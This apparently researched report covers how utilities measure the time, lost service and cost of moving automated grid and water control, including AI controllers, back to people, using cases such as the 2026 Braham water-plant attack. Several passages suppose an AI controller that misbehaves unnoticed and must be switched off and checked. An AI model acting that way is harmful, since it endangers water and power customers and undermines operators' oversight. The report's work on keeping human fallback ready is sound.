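# Measuring the cost and recovery time of returning automated utilities to manual control

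## Automated control in utilities and what going manual means

Electricity, water and pipeline companies run nearly all their equipment under automatic control. Instruments measure voltage, pressure, flow or the cloudiness of water, controllers adjust generators, pumps and valves in response, and a few operators in a control room supervise a whole region. Some of that control now uses machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Occasionally the automation fails or its owner stops trusting it, and people have to take over. Returning a control task from automation to people, whether by necessity or by choice, is called *reversion*. A utility needs to know how long reversion takes, how much service customers lose in the meantime, what it costs, and whether that cost exceeds the risk of leaving the automation on.

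The cost and recovery time of returning to manual control depend heavily on which automation is switched off. "Going manual" can mean anything from switching off a forecasting tool to sending a crew out to turn valves. Engineers commonly describe industrial control with the Purdue model, which has levels for sensors and motors at the bottom, then local controllers, then the systems that supervise a process or a site, and business networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the Purdue model to describe where AI is used. Predictive machine-learning models typically work in the lower, operational levels, and large language models in the business levels.

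### The layers of a power grid

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

Protection devices act first. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, usually within about a tenth of a second. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds, or fractions of a second, of frequency reaching a set value, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training text from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Nobody can do this by hand fast enough. A person can do little more than close the breaker afterwards, or take a line out of service if its relay is suspect.

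Generators respond next. Their spinning mass slows any change in frequency over roughly the first 12 seconds. Between about 10 and 60 seconds, their governors, which NERC compares to cruise control in a car, raise or lower output. Governors need no signal from outside the power station, and they stop a fall in frequency but do not fully restore it to 60 hertz. The grid can therefore keep running when a control centre fails, because the relays and governors still work. An operator at the station can change a generator's output from a local panel, and control-room staff can request changes by telephone. Neither replaces the governor itself. Staff of the US federal energy regulator, FERC (2017), asked eight grid organisations what they would do if the generator holding an isolated part of the grid at steady frequency lost its digital controls, and the organisations said they would give the job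 to another generator.

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from remote sites and sends commands back. At each substation a remote terminal unit, a small computer connected to the meters and switches, passes data to the control centre, which typically polls each point every two to six seconds. In manual operation, people, trucks and telephones replace this system. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), a North American Transmission Forum (NATF) paper on running a grid after losing both primary and backup control systems, calls a person doing this work a "Human Remote Terminal Unit". That person stands in a substation, reads the meters, phones in the values and works the switches on instruction. One organisation in the FERC study had planned to keep crews around the clock at certain base substations, have them inspect others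 along fixed driving routes, and visit the rest only when conditions called for it. Readings from substations without a permanent crew would then update only when someone visited, rather than every few seconds.

The energy management system, or EMS, is the control-room software with which operators monitor, control and optimise the grid. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) lists its main programs. The state estimator calculates the voltage at every junction of the network from the available measurements, and contingency analysis predicts what would follow if a given line or generator failed. Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts the output of many generators every few seconds to keep the grid in balance. It works from one number, the area control error:

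$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}$$

$NI_A$ is the actual power flow out to neighbouring areas and $NI_S$ is the scheduled flow. $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$ is the area's obligation to support frequency, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and $I_{ME}$ corrects for meter error. In NERC's worked example, an area with a $B$ of −50 is scheduled to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. $NI_A - NI_S$ is −10 and the frequency term is −5, so the error is −10 minus −5, or −5 megawatts, and the area should be generating 5 megawatts more.

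A dispatcher could do that sum with a calculator, but would struggle to repeat it at least every six seconds with fresh readings from every line that crosses the boundary, and then phone power stations with the results. Someone working by telephone would probably manage a round every few minutes and would have to accept larger errors. Some participants in the FERC study keep a small backup program that calculates the area control error from separate data links. The state estimator has no manual equivalent, so engineers fall back on studies of an offline model. NATF asked companies which of 11 capabilities they would most need in such an emergency. They ranked voice links with outside parties first, voice links with their own staff second, the area control error third, and the state estimator with contingency analysis eighth.

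Optimisers sit above all this and calculate the cheapest safe way to operate. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) recalculates every five minutes what each generator in the eastern and southern states should produce. On 24 January 2021, a software bug caused it to lose SCADA data for every region. *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) records that the transmission companies managed the security of the system in the meantime. Machine-learning tools mostly belong to this top layer too. They forecast demand or weather minutes to days ahead. When a utility goes manual, a person replaces them with an older forecasting method or with judgement.

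### The layers of a water system

NERC explains grid balancing by comparing the grid to a water utility, with pumps as generators and the tank level as frequency. The analogy fits the mechanism but not the timing, because a real tank may hold hours of supply, while spinning generators hold only seconds. Buffer time, which is how long a process stays within safe limits without human or automatic control, is therefore usually much longer in water utilities than in the grid. However, a wrong chemical dose can spoil the water well before a tank runs dry.

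Float switches and pressure-relief valves protect equipment by stopping a pump that is about to run dry or venting an overloaded pipe within seconds. A person can substitute for them only by standing next to the equipment. At the next level of control, programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) hold levels, flows and doses at set values. They recalculate many times a second, but manual operation is practical because the water takes minutes or hours to respond. An operator turns a selector on the local panel from automatic to hand, starts and stops the pump, sets the dosing pump by its dial, or turns a valve's handwheel while reading a gauge.

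SCADA collects tank levels and pump states from across the service area, typically every few seconds to minutes. Without it, someone has to drive round the sites. Optimising software sets when to pump and how much coagulant to add to make dirt clump together and settle. Operators traditionally choose the dose with a jar test, stirring different amounts into beakers of raw water and comparing how well they clear, which takes most of an hour. Pipelines are controlled in much the same way, but with compressor or pumping stations and shut-off valves in place of treatment tanks.

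### Where machine learning advises and where it acts

Recent examples on power grids are mostly advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations in real time. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant from a US national laboratory that combines a language model with grid simulations. One intended use is sorting alarms when around 1,000 arrive in an hour. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a vendor's case study on the European electricity industry association's website, describes an AI agent that runs the analysis tools in a control room and reports the results to the operator. In all three, the operator still makes the control decisions, so staff have no control task to take over if the tool is withdrawn.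 They may still have difficulty if they have stopped reading the alarms themselves.

Automation has gone further in water treatment. K-water, South Korea's state water company, completed a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022, and the company's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a plant that "operates autonomously". The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited, reports that AI runs the plant's major treatment processes, including inlet valves and chemicals (AWWA). According to notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day and 25 staff, who work in teams of four, with minimal human involvement in chemical dosing. The notes also mention a plan to equip 43 plants by 2024. The pilot and expansion had a budget of $34.6 million for 2020 to 2024 (K-water, 2025).

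Others are following. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announces a similar project at the city's Myeongjang plant, and Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a Korean research institute's demonstration of autonomous treatment control.

Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, credits the plant with 14% lower chemical use, 10% lower power consumption and a 78% gain in labour efficiency. Returning to manual control would presumably give up some of the chemical and power savings. The labour gain is a bigger problem if K-water used it to reduce crews, because fewer people would be on site to take over. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Its guidance advises utilities to limit active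 control by AI without a human in the loop, and plants like Hwaseong are at or beyond the limit of that advice.

### Three depths of reversion

The smallest reversion is from an AI optimiser to conventional automation. Logic controllers keep running the pumps, but with fixed or operator-chosen set points instead of the model's. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe, triggered by performance and safety thresholds, that returns it to "traditional automation or manual". It also wants contracts to give the operator control over disabling AI features. The main cost should be lost efficiency, provided the conventional logic still exists and someone has kept its settings current. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, so an engineer may have to find out which functions use AI before switching any off.

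Going from central automation to local control is a bigger step. The utility loses SCADA, the EMS or AGC, while relays, governors and logic controllers keep working at each site and people coordinate by telephone and by driving to sites. All eight participants told FERC that they could carry out their restoration plans this way, though more slowly and with more staff. This is their own assessment, and because the study assumed that a blackout had already happened, it provides less evidence about whether they could keep a live grid running. NATF considered continued operation across several regions for several days. It expected lower efficiency and reliability, and concluded that companies could not keep this up indefinitely, partly because the same people would also be needed for repairs.

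The deepest reversion is from local control to manual operation, in which people work the valves, pumps and switches themselves and no controller regulates the process. Water plants can do much of their work this way. On a grid, people can do the switching and make some adjustments to generators by hand, but the relays always stay automatic and the governors almost always do. A utility may also revert further at some sites than at others, with one treatment plant on handwheels and the rest on SCADA.

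### Forced and chosen reversion

A failure or an attack can force a utility into manual control. FERC cites the December 2015 cyber-attack on Ukraine's power grid as the event that showed why operators need other ways to monitor and control a grid. A utility can also choose manual control because it no longer trusts automation that is still running, which is the more likely situation with a misbehaving AI controller. Choosing when to switch lets the utility pick a quiet hour, call in staff beforehand, and switch over one unit at a time.

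Someone has to decide on a voluntary return to manual control, which takes time that a forced return does not need. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Operators who choose to go manual may also have to work from screens full of wrong readings, whereas in a forced reversion the readings may vanish, which everyone would notice. Ordinary faults have already caused this problem in Australia. In September 2022, planned work on a SCADA system in New South Wales sent incorrect readings to AEMO, and dispatch errors followed. In October 2023, a new software script mismatched 81 of about 12,000 data points in Queensland, most of them AGC controls, and automatic frequency control stopped working. Five of the 18 incidents AEMO reviewed triggered no alarm. None of these incidents involved distrusted AI, but an AI controller that reads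 or writes the same data would leave operators with the same doubt about their readings.

CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against independent evidence such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. On a grid or a large water network, this requires people at the sites even though SCADA is still working. A utility that chooses to go manual when its readings are suspect could therefore need about as many people as one that is forced to.

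Doubt about a fault or its fix also delays the return to normal operation. Participants told FERC that if a cyber event had disabled SCADA and nobody was sure of the fix, they might keep the restored grid in separate islands to avoid a second wide blackout. A utility that has switched off an AI controller faces a similar wait until it understands what went wrong, and CISA lists increased recovery time among the effects of AI that people cannot explain. Records of SCADA and EMS outages are therefore a fair guide to how well people can do the work of central automation, but a weaker guide to how long a utility takes to decide to revert to manual control or to trust the controller again.

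Aviation and nuclear power are the usual models for measuring a return to manual control because both have long timed and rehearsed it. Airline pilots practise in simulators for autopilot disconnections, and nuclear operators have to show that staff can finish certain manual actions before the plant reaches an unsafe state. In both fields, trained people are already at or near the controls, whereas a utility crew may have to drive to the substation first.

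## What to measure: times, service lost and money

When a utility reports that it "recovered in two hours" from a loss of automation, it may mean that customers had service again, or that the automation was running the plant again. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, these were at least eight days apart. On Monday 27 July 2026, an operator found that the pump at the town's water treatment plant had stopped. The city's first notice gave no cause, but an update a few hours later said the operating controls had been hit by a cyber-attack (MPR News, *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems*, 2026). Staff had the system running again within an hour and a half, according to another MPR News report, or a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). By 4 August, the city had disconnected the plant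 from the internet and its two-person public works department was still operating it manually, on site, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

### The timeline of one reversion

A log of six moments removes the ambiguity.

| Moment | What happens | Braham, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | Automation fails, or the utility withdraws it | Unknown |
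| $t_1$ | Someone notices | Monday morning, 27 July |
| $t_2$ | Someone decides to go manual | No published time |
| $t_3$ | People are in control | No published time |
| $t_4$ | Manual control delivers the target service | One and a half to two hours later, probably counting from $t_1$ |
| $t_5$ | Automation has passed its checks and is back in charge | Still to come on 4 August |

Reversion time runs from the loss or withdrawal of automation until manual control delivers the target level of service. Restoration time starts at the same moment and ends when staff have checked the automation and returned control to it. The manual period is the time during which people are in control.

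$$T_{\text{rev}} = t_4 - t_0 \qquad T_{\text{rest}} = t_5 - t_0 \qquad T_{\text{man}} = t_5 - t_3$$

Braham's reversion time may be hours longer than the published figures, because its pump may have stopped overnight and gone unnoticed until morning. In Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb that was also attacked, the outage began overnight on Sunday, according to the local outlet CCX Media.

The intermediate times matter because each delay has a different remedy. A better alarm shortens the time from $t_0$ to $t_1$. Written authority for a shift supervisor to switch off a controller shortens the time from $t_1$ to $t_2$. Driving distance and staffing largely determine the time from $t_2$ to $t_3$, and practice probably helps most between $t_3$ and $t_4$. A manager who has only the total can't tell which delay to spend money on reducing.

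Braham apparently had water flowing before the city announced the cause. People can often run a pump by hand without knowing why its controller stopped, but they need to know the cause, or at least have a clean replacement, before they can trust the controller again. So it is unsurprising that restoration took much longer than reversion.

When a utility chooses to switch off an AI controller that is still running, it notices the problem and decides to act before $t_0$ rather than after it. Staff are already in place, so the reversion time may be only minutes. That figure excludes the hours or weeks in which the controller was misbehaving and nobody acted. The utility should record this delay separately and attribute any harm during it to leaving the automation on.

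The target level of service also needs to be explicit. It could be normal flow to every customer, or enough pressure for indoor use and fire hydrants with a ban on watering lawns. The same crew will reach an easier target sooner, so two utilities can compare their reversion times only if they used the same target.

### Whether manual control is feasible

Buffer time, the safe period without any control, depends on what has failed. Layers of automation that still work, such as a generator's governor, count as part of the process because people do not have to replace them. In the July attacks, the harm to each utility depended partly on whether the affected controller was monitoring equipment or controlling it, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning from the FBI and EPA, the US federal police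 and environmental agencies. If a utility has lost only its readings, its pumps may keep running, at least until something needs adjusting.

A water system's buffer ends when pressure falls too low, which can happen before the tank is empty. The FBI and EPA warn that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025) describes how a computer problem in July 2025 led to a water shutdown and a boil-water advisory in three Minneapolis suburbs. The same suburbs had come within an hour of running out of tap water in an earlier emergency, when a storm cut power to the pumps and a large main burst.

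Buffer time also varies with the hour and with how much water customers use. A tower that is full before dawn may be much lower after breakfast. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that Braham for a time had only the water in its tower, and the city asked residents to use less so that it would last. Plymouth kept its water levels and quality unchanged by using manual procedures. Stengle and Tucker reported that its communications were back by Tuesday afternoon, so Plymouth had a restoration time of more than a day but lost no service.

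Manual capacity is the share of normal throughput that people can deliver by hand, and endurance is how long staff and supplies can sustain it. Both depend on the equipment as well as the crew. The Journal's *Protecting utilities, never finished, never enough* (2026), about the utility in New Ulm, Minnesota, notes that manual operation may fail if a pump's motor is already damaged, and that running without remote monitoring takes more staff. If the motor has burnt out and there is no spare, manual capacity at that pump is zero regardless of staffing.

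Manual control works only if people reach the target before the buffer runs out and can then keep going until the automation returns. Writing $B$ for buffer time and $E$ for endurance:

$$T_{\text{rev}} < B \quad \text{and} \quad E > T_{\text{man}}$$

A planner should use unfavourable values, with the tower at its daily low, the crew at home at night, and demand high during a hot week. Comparing the average buffer with the average reversion time can show a comfortable margin even when the utility would fail on one night in ten.

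The endurance condition is harder to apply, because nobody knows at the start how long the manual period will be. CISA (2026) reported that the July attacks had led to "sustained manual operations" and boil-water notices. A two-person department can probably cover a weekend, but whether it can cover a month depends on holidays, illness and how much other work can wait. Braham's mayor said that adding another employee would strain the city's budget. A city may also decide never to reconnect its plant to the internet, in which case the manual period ends when the city accepts either another arrangement or on-site operation itself as normal.

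### How much service was lost

Two reversions that take the same time can differ greatly in how much customers lose. Engineers who study resilience usually deal with this by plotting performance against time. Bruneau and colleagues proposed the standard measure in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes. They took the quality of infrastructure as a percentage, $Q(t)$, and added up the shortfall from the earthquake until full recovery:

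$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} [100 - Q(t)]\, dt$$

Here $t_1$ is the moment of full recovery. Many engineers call the plot a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually measures performance. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026), a review of energy networks, finds that area measures of this kind are still widely used.

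For a reversion, the comparison should be with the baseline, meaning the performance the automated system would have delivered over the same hours and conditions, which a utility can estimate from its operating records. With $Q_0(t)$ as the baseline and $Q(t)$ as actual performance, the service lost is

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_5} [Q_0(t) - Q(t)]\, dt$$

If $Q$ is in cubic metres an hour, $L$ is in cubic metres. The integral runs to $t_5$ because manual operation may meet its target and still fall short of what the automation would have done. If manual performance sometimes exceeds the baseline, a utility should count only the shortfalls, because extra water at 3 a.m. does not make up for a shortage at 8 a.m. If the automation is an AI controller that the utility no longer trusts, the baseline should be the controller's performance when working properly. The utility should count the errors the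 controller might have made as part of the risk of leaving it on.

The choice of what to plot matters as much as the formula. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) adapts the Bruneau measure by using the quality of the service instead of the quality of the assets. This suits reversion well because a town's taps can run dry while every pump is in perfect condition, and a water tower can keep everyone supplied while a plant is down for hours. The service plotted could be water flow, the share of a treatment plant's output that meets the cloudiness limit, or the megawatts of demand a grid operator is supplying.

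A utility with many sites can work out the area without tracking each one. *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events* (2023) plots the cumulative numbers of outages and restorations, and the area between the two lines equals the area of the performance curve. This area is therefore the sum of the times at which sites were restored minus the sum of the times at which they stopped, regardless of the order in which they came back. Suppose three pumping stations stop at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, and crews have them running by hand at 10:00, 11:00 and 14:00. As hours of the day, the restoration times add up to 35 and the stopping times to 27.5, so the town has lost 7.5 station-hours.

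An area can hide very different experiences, however. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks of computer-controlled systems, considers a disturbance that starts at size $r_0$ and decays exponentially at rate $\lambda$:

$$\int_0^\infty r_0 e^{-\lambda t}\, dt = \frac{r_0}{\lambda}$$

The paper applies this to risk, but the same arithmetic works for lost service. A 50% drop with a decay time ($1/\lambda$) of 2 hours and a 10% drop with a decay time of 10 hours each amount to one lost hour of full service. Customers might barely notice the 10% drop, while the 50% drop could leave the top floors of buildings without water. Reports therefore need to give the depth of the drop as well as the area. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the usual measures into magnitude, duration, integral and rate.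 A utility could reasonably record one of each: the lowest level of service, the reversion time, the area, and how fast service rose once people were in control.

One curve also describes only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a paper on how researchers measure resilience, argues that a set of curves reveals more about a system's general capacity to cope. One good reversion on a mild Tuesday, with a full tower and four people on shift, is weak evidence of how well one would go on a holiday night.

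### Where to stop the clock

The measured recovery time of a transmission grid can depend heavily on the chosen end point. Dobson and Ekisheva (2022), in *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?*, analysed about 62,000 automatic outages of high-voltage lines and other equipment in North America between 2015 and 2021. They grouped outages that started close together and studied the 352 groups with at least ten outages. The median time from the first restoration to the last was 69 hours, but only 31 hours to the second-to-last. On average, waiting for the final item took up 41% of the restoration period. The delay might come from a mountain line in winter, and may make little difference to customers because grids have spare paths. Dobson and Ekisheva therefore advise against using the last restoration as the end point.

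NERC's analysts often measure recovery time to the point at which 95% of the equipment is back in service. In *Grid Restoration After Extreme Weather Events*, Ekisheva, Pratt and colleagues (2023) found that 95% restoration took on average 58% of the full duration in the eight weather events of 2021 that each caused 20 or more outages. After Hurricane Ida, 95% restoration took 19.1 days and restoring the last item took 124, so the recovery time differs by a factor of six depending on which endpoint is used. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, Kachadurian (2025) reports 7.6 and 33.4 days in *How NERC Measures and Tracks Resilience of the BPS*, a presentation on the bulk power system.

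The 95% level has a practical basis as well as a statistical one. *The improvement in transmission resilience metrics from reduced outages or faster restoration* (2025) explains that utilities often need about that much of the transmission system back in service before they can re-energise local networks and start serving customers. NERC calls reaching this level functional restoration.

The figure does not automatically apply to other systems. The power stations that Ida knocked out took 34 days to return in full, and restoring 95% of their capacity took 97% of that time, so measuring to 95% would have shortened the result very little. When an event affects fewer than 20 items, at least 95% are back only when the last one returns. Dobson and Ekisheva smooth this out by interpolating between restoration times, but across their events, which typically had about 14 outages, the median time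 to 95% was still 65 hours, close to the 69 for full restoration. A town with six pumping stations gains nothing from a 95% rule. It would do better to define the end point by function, for example safe pressure in every district, and to name any site that must be included, such as a hospital.

These are records of physical damage, mostly from storms, so they are little help in estimating how many hours people need to take over from a control system. The need to define the end point before timing anything still applies. For an AI controller, the end point could be when the utility switches it back on, lets it act without a person approving each change, or ends the extra monitoring. These could be weeks apart. The definition of restoration time suggests using the moment when the controller is back in charge, so any time when it only advises and people still decide counts as manual.

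### What one reversion costs

The cost of one event is the sum of five parts:

$$C_{\text{event}} = vL + C_{\text{labour}} + C_{\text{inefficiency}} + C_{\text{harm}} + C_{\text{return}}$$

$L$ is the service lost, and $v$ is what a unit of it is worth to customers. The price on the bill is usually too low to use for $v$, because most people would pay far more than the price of a bucket of water to avoid a day without any. Extra labour means the hours beyond what the automated plant would have needed. Inefficiency covers the additional energy, chemicals or fuel. Harm includes illness, flooding, damaged equipment and the trouble of boiling water. The FBI and EPA had reports of flooding and lost pressure from the July attacks.

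The cost of return covers the checks made between deciding to restore the automation and relying on it. After an attack, the FBI and EPA recommend comparing the program in each controller with a known good version, checking backups for malicious code before loading them, and reviewing the logs of connected devices. CISA advises keeping a clean copy of each controller's program, which should make these checks quicker. An AI controller is likely to need more checks. Comparing files can confirm that nobody has altered the model, but if the model's own behaviour was the problem, an unaltered copy has the same fault. Staff would have to test the model on past data, or run it for a while without giving it control, and the utility would have to pay for manual operation in the meantime.

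The yearly cost adds the spending that keeps manual operation possible:

$$C_{\text{year}} = C_{\text{readiness}} + f \times C_{\text{event}}$$

Readiness cost covers staff, training, drills and equipment, with the price of long-lasting equipment spread over its life. The frequency $f$ is the expected number of reversions a year. If events differ a lot, estimating a frequency and a cost for each kind and adding up the products works better. A utility can use these figures to weigh manual readiness against the risk of automation.

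This formula needs the mean across events rather than the median. Dobson and Ekisheva found that the median restoration time in the eastern North American grid was 72 hours, but a few very long hurricane restorations raised the mean to 379 hours. The median better describes how long restoration usually takes, but a budget based on it would leave out most of the cost if reversions have a similarly long tail. That seems plausible for events that end only when someone has found an obscure fault. Few utilities will have enough reversions of their own to estimate the tail, so they may have to add a rare, long event by judgement.

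### Costs that are easy to miss or count twice

The cost most likely to be left out is the time of salaried staff. If a town's two operators spend a week at the plant on their usual pay, the accounts show no extra cost, but nobody has read meters, flushed hydrants or repaired leaks that week. The utility should value those hours, including any spent on drills, at what the displaced work was worth. The operators' pay is a reasonable first estimate.

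Deferred maintenance can lead a utility to count the same work twice. If the utility has already included the operators' hours in the cost of reverting to manual control, it should not add the overtime they later work to catch up on maintenance. It should add only the cost of further consequences of the delay, such as a bearing that fails because nobody greased it.

Adding the utility's lost revenue also counts the same water twice if $v$ reflects everything customers would have paid for it, because $v$ then already includes the price. Likewise, bottled water that residents buy can be counted under lost service or harm, but not both.

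Other costs come from the attack or fault itself. *Braham hit with ransomware attack*, a report by the local radio station WCMP, gives a total of $46,973 for the ransom, response team and forensic work after an earlier attack on the city's computers. Similar costs from an attack on the water plant would not be costs of reversion, because the city would face them whether or not anyone could run the pumps by hand. A simple rule is to include a cost only if going manual changes it. This rule excludes the cost of replacing a hacked controller but includes the cost of paying someone to stand beside the pump until the new controller arrives.

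When the reversion is voluntary, however, the investigation is a cost of the reversion under this rule. A utility that switches off a suspect AI controller has to investigate before switching it on again, whereas it might never have paid for an investigation if it had left the controller running. If the investigation finds a dangerous fault, the utility also benefits from it.

Braham's insurance covered all but a $1,000 deductible of that $46,973. A city deciding how much to spend on its own protection might reasonably consider the $1,000 and its future premiums. A regulator should use the full amount and add customers' losses, which nobody records in their accounts.

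### A worked example: a town water plant

A hypothetical town has a tower that holds 1,000 cubic metres of usable water, and its residents use a steady 50 cubic metres an hour. The plant's automation fails when the tower is full, and production stops. The buffer time is 1,000 ÷ 50, or 20 hours. After 3 hours, staff have the plant running by hand at the full 50 cubic metres an hour, which leaves a margin of 17 hours. By then the tower has supplied 150 cubic metres and still holds 850. The town runs the plant manually for five days and then returns it to automatic control.

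Customers have lost nothing. A performance curve for the plant's output would show a loss of 150 cubic metres, but a curve for water at the tap would stay flat. The tap curve is the one to use in the cost formula.

Manual operation needs two extra people around the clock for five days, which is 2 × 24 × 5 = 240 person-hours. The other costs are energy, chemicals and the checks before switching the automation back on.

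| Part of the event cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | None at the tap | $0 |
| Extra labour | 240 hours × $60 | $14,400 |
| Inefficiency | Extra energy and chemicals | $1,600 |
| Harm | None | $0 |
| Return to automation | Checks | $4,000 |
| Total | | $20,000 |

An event like this once every ten years would add $2,000 a year to the readiness cost. Labour and inefficiency cost $3,200 a day, so a manual period of ten days instead of five would raise the cost of the event to $36,000. The endurance condition would also become harder to meet, because keeping two extra people on duty around the clock requires filling six eight-hour shifts every day.

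Reversion time barely affects this bill as long as it stays below 20 hours. Cutting it from 10 hours to 3 would save the town little or nothing in this event, but it would be valuable on a day when the tower started nearly empty.

Suppose instead that reversion takes 30 hours, because the only person who knows the manual procedure is away. The tower runs dry after 20 hours, so the town has no water for the next 10 and residents go without 500 cubic metres. If the five manual days cost the same as before, the event costs $20,000 plus $500v$, plus any harm. At $40 a cubic metre, the lost water would add another $20,000. Harm is also no longer zero, because empty pipes can let in contamination, and the town would probably have to tell residents to boil their water for some time after the flow resumed.

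An appeal to save water could prevent this. If residents cut their use to 30 cubic metres an hour from the second hour onwards, the 900 cubic metres then in the tower last another 30 hours, which keeps the taps running until the crew is ready. Residents still forgo 20 cubic metres an hour for 28 hours, or 560 cubic metres, which is more than the 500 they would have lost in the dry spell. But the town is much better off, because people give up car washing before drinking water and the pipes stay full. The right $v$ for those 560 cubic metres is therefore far lower, so a utility that compared only the areas would pick the wrong plan.

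A town that reverts quickly can still run out of water if its manual capacity is too low. If the crew takes over after 3 hours but can produce only 40 cubic metres an hour, 80% of normal, the tower drains by 10 cubic metres an hour. Its remaining 850 cubic metres last 85 hours, about a day and a half short of the five days needed. To get through all five days without asking anyone to use less, the crew would have to produce about 43 cubic metres an hour, or 86% of normal.

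## Operating records: normal performance and control-system outages

The lost-service formula compares actual performance with a baseline, and the best source for that baseline is usually the utility's own operating log. Automated plants record almost everything, so finding data is easier than choosing which hours to compare.

### Building a baseline

The measures have to be sensitive to the layer of automation that people are replacing. After a large generator failure, Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, measures how far frequency falls and how strongly generators respond in the first minute. The operator then has until the fifteenth minute to recover the area control error. Automatic generation control (AGC) acts mostly in that later period, so a utility that looked only at the first minute would probably see no effect from losing it.

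For a water utility, the obvious measures are pressure at the highest or most distant taps and the chlorine residual, the chlorine left in the water to kill germs on its way to customers. The lowest reading matters more than the average because of the risk of contamination. Grids and water systems should both record unmet demand and the cost per unit delivered.

The baseline hours should match the manual hours in season, load and weather, because differences in these conditions can be mistaken for an effect of manual control. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports a similar problem in Québec, where one measure of how well the grid stops a fall in frequency declined significantly between 2020 and 2024. NERC traced this to an unusual number of events between May and October 2023, which lowered the average because the grid typically has less spinning mass in those months.

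Forced and planned reversions to manual control bias a comparison with automated operation in opposite directions unless the periods compared had similar operating conditions. A utility that chooses when to go manual will pick a quiet hour, so its manual results look good beside a yearly average. A failure may well come during a storm, when automation would also have performed worse than usual, so the manual results look bad beside the same average.

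Analysts can compare a period of manual control with the same hours on the 20 most similar days, judged by weekday, demand and temperature. Suppose a water plant's treatment cost on those days averaged 30 cents a cubic metre, with a standard deviation of 2 cents. A manual day at 33 cents is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If costs follow a normal distribution, a cost at least that high would occur by chance on about one day in 15. Five such days in a row would be stronger evidence than one, but weaker than five days spread over different weeks, because the same week's weather affects consecutive days.

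The average alone can misrepresent normal performance. In 2024, the western North American grid's frequency response averaged 4,566 megawatts per 0.1 hertz over 15 events, according to NERC, but the median was 2,220 and individual events ranged from 1,279 to 20,920. NERC links the extreme values to large batteries. A response of 2,200 during a manual period would be typical for that year, even though it is less than half the average.

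Baselines also go out of date as the grid changes. The American Public Power Association, reporting on NERC's 2026 review, notes that solar, wind and battery capacity kept growing rapidly in 2025 and is changing how operators run the grid. A short baseline avoids old data but gives single events more weight. In WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which covers the western grid, one large outage in the last quarter of 2025 turned several indicators red. For a distrusted AI controller, the baseline should end before the controller first showed signs of trouble.

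### CPS1 and BAAL

North American grids already have two standard measures of balancing, both based on the area control error (ACE). Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* includes a grid operator's scorecard that tracks both monthly.

Control Performance Standard 1, or CPS1, scores whether an area's errors tend to help or hurt the frequency of the whole grid. For each minute, it multiplies the area's error by the frequency error and then averages the products over 12 months:

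$$\text{CPS1} = 100\% \times \left(2 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_1^2}\ \text{average}\left[\frac{\text{ACE}}{-10B} \times (F_A - F_S)\right]\right)$$

$B$, $F_A$ and $F_S$ mean the same as in the ACE formula, and $\epsilon_1$ is a target for normal frequency variation, 0.018 hertz in the eastern grid. An area has to score at least 100%. NERC's example area, with a $B$ of −50, was 5 megawatts short while frequency was 0.01 hertz too high. Its shortage was pulling frequency back towards 60, so that minute would score about 231%. If the same area were 50 megawatts short with frequency at 59.97 hertz, the minute would score about −726%.

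The Balancing Authority ACE Limit, or BAAL, is a limit on the error itself, and it tightens as frequency moves away from its scheduled value:

$$\text{BAAL} = -10B \times \frac{(3\epsilon_1)^2}{F_A - F_S}$$

An area may not stay beyond the limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. At 59.97 hertz, the example area's limit is −48.6 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt shortage is beyond it. At 59.985 hertz, the limit is −97.2 megawatts, so the same shortage is within it.

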